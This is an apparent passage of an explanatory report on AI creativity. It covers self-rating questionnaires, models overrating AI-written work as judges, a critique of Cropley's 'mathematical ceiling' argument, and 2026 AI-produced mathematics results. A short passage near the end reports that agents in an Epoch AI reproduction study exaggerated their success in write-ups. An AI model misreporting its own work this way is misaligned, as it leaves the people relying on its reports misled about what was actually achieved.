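Each chatbot answered the Short Scale of Creative Self, a questionnaire for people. It has 11 statements, according to *Shared variance in creative self-beliefs*, which also used it. Some are about identity, such as "I think I am a creative person", and others are about ability, such as "I trust my creative abilities". People rate their agreement from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely Yes". In people, the scores are related to actual creative ability. We can't assume the same of chatbots, which might reject "I think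 I am a creative person" simply because they are not people.

The chatbots then took a verbal test from the Evaluation of Potential Creativity, a standard set of creativity tasks that *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* also recommends for AI. The test measures convergent-integrative thinking, the ability to combine several elements into one finished piece. Each chatbot scored its own work and the other chatbots' work, and human experts scored all of it. The researchers also tried to improve the chatbots' work with humour and with dynamic assessment, in which the tester gives help during the test.

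This design can separate a chatbot's preference for its own work from a general tendency to rate chatbots' stories too highly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gives its own story 6 out of 7 and the other chatbots' stories 5.5 on average, while the experts give all of them 4. The chatbot overrates its own story by 2 points and the others by 1.5, so only half a point reflects a preference for its own work. Without the ratings of other chatbots' stories, a researcher might attribute the full 2 points to that preference.

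The study produced 21 observations about the chatbots and six practical suggestions for people who use them, but it is too small to establish whether chatbots' self-ratings on the questionnaire predict their performance. Three chatbots can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings by self-rating and by performance would match by chance one time in six. The questionnaire results also depend on the wording of the statements, which in earlier experiments was enough to change a model's apparent personality. A convincing study would need dozens of models, several wordings of the questionnaire and many pieces of work from each model.

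### Why models overrate AI writing

Larger studies have tested models as judges of creativity, and their ratings differ from people's in a consistent direction. Domanti and colleagues took 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork, some from 81 psychology students and the rest from 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o. Two trained people rated them all without knowing their origin. OCSAI, a similar trained system called CLAUS, and ChatGPT-4o itself then rated the same answers. The researchers divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half according to each rater's own scores. These are the averages out of 5:

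| Source of the answers | Trained people | OCSAI | CLAUS | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.62 | 2.96 | 2.37 |

The two human raters ranked the more creative students first, while all three automatic raters ranked ChatGPT first. The human ratings have weaknesses too. The two raters gave 94% of the answers a 2, which left little room for differences between the groups. The researchers also split the students by score but didn't split ChatGPT's sessions, which gave the higher-scoring half of the students an advantage over ChatGPT.

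ChatGPT is more likely to have preferred its own answers because they were detailed than because it recognised them. OCSAI and CLAUS are different models and also preferred ChatGPT's answers, and earlier tests found that models are poor at identifying their own writing. A chatbot's answer might describe filling a shoe with sand, adding pebbles and making a tiny rake from toothpicks, where a person would probably just say "a portable Zen garden". When Domanti and colleagues had the systems rate only the core idea, their preference for ChatGPT's answers disappeared.

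However, Domanti and colleagues cite another study in which OCSAI still preferred machine-written answers after the researchers had cut them down to their core ideas. *AI is Misled by GenAI* (Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, 2025) compares answers from seven models with versions reworded to sound more human, and also attributes a bias in automatic ratings to style. A model that rates its own idea highly may still be responding to how fully it has described the idea.

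In the fiction study, Tutone and colleagues also had a language model judge the stories without telling it who had written them. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90. It preferred the AI stories on all 11 qualities, including surprise, where people had slightly favored the human stories. A chatbot may therefore deny that AI can be truly creative when a user asks, yet give AI stories full marks for creativity when it judges them blind, and neither response measures creativity.

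The judge was not much better at telling good human stories from bad ones. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges rank everything in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The model's agreement with people was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was highest, at 0.31, for elaboration, which is easier to see in the text. The model's ratings of creativity also followed elaboration more closely than any other quality, whereas people's followed novelty, originality, surprise and value, among others.

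Models may also use a different standard for novelty. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), six models rated the importance of various signs of novelty, with 7.00 the highest rating. On average, they rated a paradigm shift 6.77 and combination 6.00. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a chatbot that describes its own ideas as mere recombination and reserves "true" creativity for breakthroughs.

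A judge of originality also has to know what already exists. A language model was trained on a great deal of text, but it can't search that text for an idea, and it has to look up anything published after its training cutoff. It may present a forgotten joke as its own, or dismiss a new idea as unoriginal because the wording is familiar. Human experts have the same problem on a smaller scale, but they can usually remember where they came across their field's ideas.

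Software that searches for copied text can't establish whether an idea is new. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) describes the Creativity Index, which looks for reused phrases in large collections of web text. A plagiarized idea with every sentence reworded would score higher on this measure than a new invention described in stock phrases. In the fiction study, the index had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity. To check whether an idea is new, someone has to search for earlier versions of it, including ones that are worded differently.

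### The argument for a mathematical ceiling

The engineering professor David Cropley bases his claim that a language model will "never" produce anything truly original and effective on a calculation. *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) explains its steps.

Cropley starts from the standard definition and scores creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. He then considers how a model continues "The cat sat on the…". "Mat" is the most probable word and fits well, but everybody expects it. "Red wrench" is unexpected, but it makes little sense. Cropley concludes that a model can gain novelty only by giving up effectiveness, and he treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness in a straight-line relationship. If E is effectiveness, this gives:

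creativity = E × (1 − E) = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)²

The squared term can't be negative, so creativity peaks at 0.25, when E is 0.5. A very safe word with E = 0.9 and a very odd one with E = 0.1 both score 0.09. Cropley compares the maximum with research on human creativity and places it at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work. The University of South Australia release presents this as a limit on current designs and says expert-level creativity would need a new architecture.

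The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is built into the assumption that novelty equals 1 − E. Under that rule, nothing could be both highly novel and highly effective, whoever made it. Cropley accepts that people can combine the two, so he has to explain why the rule applies only to models. His reason is that a model chooses words by probability.

But a word's probability doesn't measure how well it fits. Suppose twenty words would complete the sentence about the cat equally well, and the model gives each a probability of 0.05. If effectiveness were the same as probability, each word would have an effectiveness of only 0.05, although all of them fit. Their probabilities are low only because they share a total of 1. A model can therefore choose an improbable word without losing any effectiveness.

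Probability is also a poor measure of novelty, because it reflects how likely the model is to produce something, not whether people have already thought of it. Post-training can make a correct proof step highly probable even if hardly anyone has written it down. Conversely, a model may give a low probability to a common local saying that rarely appeared in its training text.

Whole works cause further trouble for the argument. Kekulé's idea that benzene is a ring was new to chemistry, but "the molecule is a ring" is made of common words in a common order. What was new was the claim, and no single word in it was unusual. A long text can also be very improbable without being original. If a model writes a 500-token story and every token had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole story is:

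0.9^500 ≈ 10^−23

The exact wording of a story is almost certainly new, but the story may still be completely trite. So we can't tell whether a work is creative just from how predictable its words are or how improbable the whole text is.

The fiction study tests whether the predictability of a story's words is related to how readers rate the story, although Tutone and colleagues didn't design it to test Cropley's argument. They calculated each story's perplexity, which is higher the less predictable its words are to a language model. If unpredictable words made a story novel, readers should have found high-perplexity stories more original. Instead, perplexity had a weak negative correlation with nearly every quality that readers rated. The results supported Cropley's idea about effectiveness slightly better. Readers found stories with more predictable words somewhat more effective, but the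 correlation between perplexity and effectiveness was only −0.23.

Cropley also cites studies in which AI stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. Other results are higher, including his own 2023 result, noted by Haase and colleagues, which put GPT-4 at about the 83rd percentile on the word test. He could reasonably reply that this test measures only half of creativity, since it ignores effectiveness. The comparisons with students and amateur writers don't refute his claim about professionals either. That claim remains an open question for experiments, because the formula can't settle it in advance.

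### Choosing among many attempts

According to Dolan, Cropley assumes that a model either always picks the most probable word or samples in a simple way, and that nobody edits the results. Writers and scientists don't usually publish their first idea, and a model's users can likewise ask for many ideas and keep the best. As with repeated attempts at a problem, the benefit depends on how well whoever chooses can recognise a good result.

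Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality. The idea with the highest score among n independent ideas will then have an average quality of:

average of all ideas + r × m × (standard deviation of the ideas)

Here m is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table shows the share of the model's own ideas that an idea of this quality would beat.

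| Judge's correlation with true quality | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 0.35 | 71% | 81% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The formula also shows why variety matters. If the model keeps producing the same idea in different words, the standard deviation is close to zero, and even a perfect judge has little to choose from. However, the formula assumes a bell curve for convenience, and that assumption is least reliable for the most extreme ideas.

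On human stories, the model that judged fiction for Tutone and colleagues would belong roughly in the 0.35 row, because a Kendall's τ of 0.23 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 if the scores are normally distributed. It gave all the AI stories the same score, so using it to pick the most creative of a hundred AI stories would have been no better than picking one at random.

Comparing ideas directly may work much better than scoring each one separately. Tan and colleagues had a language model judge the novelty of solutions to practical problems in pairs, and its rankings of 30 solutions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's. The test was small and covered a narrow kind of problem, but if the result held more widely, a pairwise judge choosing among 10 ideas would do slightly better than the weaker judge choosing among 1,000.

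## New results by AI in mathematics and science

Open problems in mathematics test an AI system's claim that "I cannot innovate" more directly than stories or unusual uses for a fork do. If mathematicians have looked for a proof for decades, a correct one is almost certainly new to humanity, and a computer can often check it without relying on anyone's taste. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of such problems.

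### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function are the inputs at which it equals zero, and they determine how the prime numbers are distributed. These inputs are complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even integers, every zero has a real part of 1/2, so that they all lie on one vertical line.

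On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with an internal version of Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, two independent groups of Lean specialists declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

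Such a check can still mislead if the formal statement doesn't mean what readers think it means. For example, if the statement accidentally included contradictory assumptions, Lean would accept a proof of anything. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, when two tools compared them. The checkers also confirmed that the proof used no extra unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

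Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), one of Claude's contributions was to suggest how long to make the argument's chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another.

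The proof refutes the claim that Claude can contribute nothing new to mathematics. It doesn't show that Claude would have found the proof without a mathematician choosing the direction, or that only an AI could have found it. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shown colleagues an unfinished proof written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through his 900-page draft. If it is correct, Masullo may have been first, although the two proofs could contain different ideas.

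Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Understanding AI reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. A chatbot that called the problem out of reach would have been wrong, but well-informed people held similar views.

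### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model to give a full solution even if the problem was open, which discouraged it from replying with a disclaimer.

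*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through cases.

These figures show how a model can be right about most individual problems but wrong about its general ability. The full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed, so a model that answered "I can't solve this" to every problem would have been right about 94% of the time. If it had then concluded that it could not produce new mathematics, it would have been wrong. A useful forecast would have to identify in advance which problems the model could solve.

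Researchers could test whether the model can do this if they had the full list of problems, including the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the failures for the sake of open science, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The withdrawn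 and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, so the errors are a reason to treat results with and without one differently, but not to dismiss the whole release.

The most striking result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of Riemann's conjecture. The model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region that narrows further up the plane. The proof also limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors, compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For primes below 10^24, that is an error of up to about 10^21 instead of 10^12. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, this result has a Lean proof, but it didn't come from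 the standard three-hour procedure, and people edited the paper to make it more readable.

### Two assumptions about what computers can do

A day before OpenAI's release, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast any program can solve certain problems. In the 3SUM problem, a program receives n numbers and must find out whether any three add up to zero. The best methods took roughly n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP), a program must find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The best methods took roughly n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard.

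The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, so the practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, 3SUM would run faster by a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1.02, and the method's extra complexity could easily cancel that. The result matters because it shows that the assumptions were false, so every argument that relied on them needs a new basis.

In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams says that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The model therefore deserves the credit for refuting the assumptions, but someone who judged it only by the published paper would overestimate how clear and strong its own proof was.

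### What was new in one result

An earlier, less famous result is better evidence of what a model can do with little expert help. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote programs, tested ideas on known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

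Claude still didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did find a better answer to a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. (The November proof has since raised it to 100%.)

Claude's proof combined two existing lines of work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, which relied on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians later found ways to use these techniques without that assumption. The second was a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The proof uses a quadratic form, a kind of formula, in which zeros on the line are associated with positive values and zeros off the line with negative ones. Claude then inferred from two overall totals how many zeros must be on the line.

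Ordinary numbers can illustrate this kind of inference. For any list of numbers with a positive sum:

number of positive values ≥ (sum of the values)² / (sum of their squares)

If 100 numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 150, then at least 67 of them must be positive, because the number of positive ones can't be less than 100² / 150, or about 66.7. The two totals are enough to calculate this minimum. Claude's proof is much more complicated, but it also obtains a minimum count from totals that mathematicians already knew how to estimate.

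The tools were familiar to specialists, and the new step was to treat the positive and negative parts together. Copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts then examined the proof, and Claude helped produce a version that passed a Lean check. Sumner had chosen the original problem but left the mathematical decisions to Claude, so Claude made the decision to move to the related question.

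Anthropic says Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because its training text described open problems as hard and AI as limited. This is one of the few documented cases of a model doubting it could make progress and then making a discovery. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped, but the second attempt also went much deeper, and no comparison run left out the encouraging messages. Claude's doubts were partly right, since it didn't prove the hypothesis it had been asked about.

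### Which kinds of creativity the results show

The 67.2% result is a clear case of what Boden calls combinational creativity, because it joined lines of work that others had kept apart. It is also exploratory, since Claude stayed within established methods. The quasi-Riemann proof seems similar. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that it used many things people "had toyed with" but had not put together. Leech and colleagues note that the proof includes a new sieve (a method of counting numbers by filtering out others) and that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A chatbot could fairly call either proof recombination, but that would not rule out innovation.

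It is less clear whether any of the results is transformational, meaning that it changed the rules of its field. Refuting the 3SUM assumption removed a rule that other researchers had worked under, as Kekulé's benzene ring did. But Kekulé's idea itself broke the rule, while a proof can overturn a long-held assumption using entirely conventional steps. The importance of the result therefore doesn't show that the model's thinking was unconventional.

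The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for transformational creativity by an AI. Keating's first impression was that its approach was completely different. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new type of mathematics would probably be transformational in Boden's sense, and a new connection would probably be combinational. But this was a prediction, and the actual proof may have needed neither. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof, so Franceschelli and Musolesi's view that agents lack transformational creativity has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

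Who chooses the problems also matters, because finding a good question is a large part of research. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and the two computer-science problems, but OpenAI's model may have posed some of the questions in OpenAI's release. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

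### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

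In the past, a mathematician who found a proof generally understood it and could teach it to others. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came two months after the statement. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody fully understands why the proof works. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, told reporters that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia.

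A proof that nobody fully understands can still be valuable. Mathematicians have worked out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true in hundreds of papers and books, and they can now treat those consequences as proved. But the proof has not yet provided ideas that people can apply elsewhere. The medallists' argument is therefore about how much such results are worth, and it doesn't support a chatbot's claim that AI cannot produce new ones.

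Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a related weakness in The Washington Post (2026). He says that he solves problems as part of a broader programme, whereas the models "don't have broader agendas". He said this in June, before the results described here, but they don't contradict him, because solving hundreds of separate problems doesn't require knowing why any of them matters. A model that said it had no research programme might be right, even if it could solve problems that people with such programmes have failed to solve.

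### Research ideas that need experiments

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. An idea for a new drug or a better way of training models may sound original and still fail when someone tries it. Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto show how much this can matter.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared proposals written by 49 researchers in language processing with proposals a language model generated on the same topics. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ones. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

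*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a model or a human. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Ratings, including those for novelty, fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

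A reader of only the first study could have concluded that the model was a more original researcher than the experts. The models tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the results reversed because reviewers can judge a proposal only by how promising it sounds, and that is still true. The same caution applies when a model rates its own research ideas before anyone has tested them.

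Agents' reports on work they have finished can also be unreliable. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI had agents try to reproduce a research advance that they had not seen, and some of their write-ups exaggerated their success. A mathematician who receives a Lean proof can ignore the model's account of how well it did, but someone who receives a research report has to check the code and data, and perhaps repeat the experiment.

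### What one system's success shows about another

A verified discovery shows that one system could make that discovery under particular conditions. The 67.2% result came from an unreleased model, using a program that let it run code and coordinate copies of itself. The model produced 31 million tokens of output, as much text as 62,000 chatbot replies of 500 tokens each. It had already tried 650 ideas without success, so even one model's record depends on how long someone lets it work.

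OpenAI's model needed less computing for most of its results, but outsiders cannot yet run it. Sutherland argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should not treat claims about solving problems with one agent and one prompt as established until they can repeat them. The proofs can be correct however the model found them, but to judge what a single prompt can achieve, users need to know how many attempts and how much selection were involved.

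Some discoveries don't require such unusual conditions. Meta reported that Muse Spark, used through its ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions to all ten problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens, so cost isn't always an obstacle either. But mathematicians worked with Meta's model and people prepared OpenAI's manuscripts, so neither case is the same as getting a discovery by typing a question into a free chatbot.

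Chatbots are not reliable judges of other AI systems' discoveries either. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опублікувала 722 математичні роботи, але вчені вже знайшли в них помилки* (2026) reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's prominent October results, the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Recommending an audit was sensible if the result had no Lean proof, but calling it a hallucination was a much stronger claim. thezvi reports that when people described the October results to AI models as a hypothetical, some models called them impossible.

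AI systems may also overstate their abilities more often. Training text from 2027 will include reports that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, just as earlier training text included claims that machines cannot originate anything. A small, cheap chatbot could then tell users that it can make mathematical discoveries because "AI" has made them. It would be relying on the reputation of other systems, as GLM-4.5 apparently did when it identified itself as Claude.
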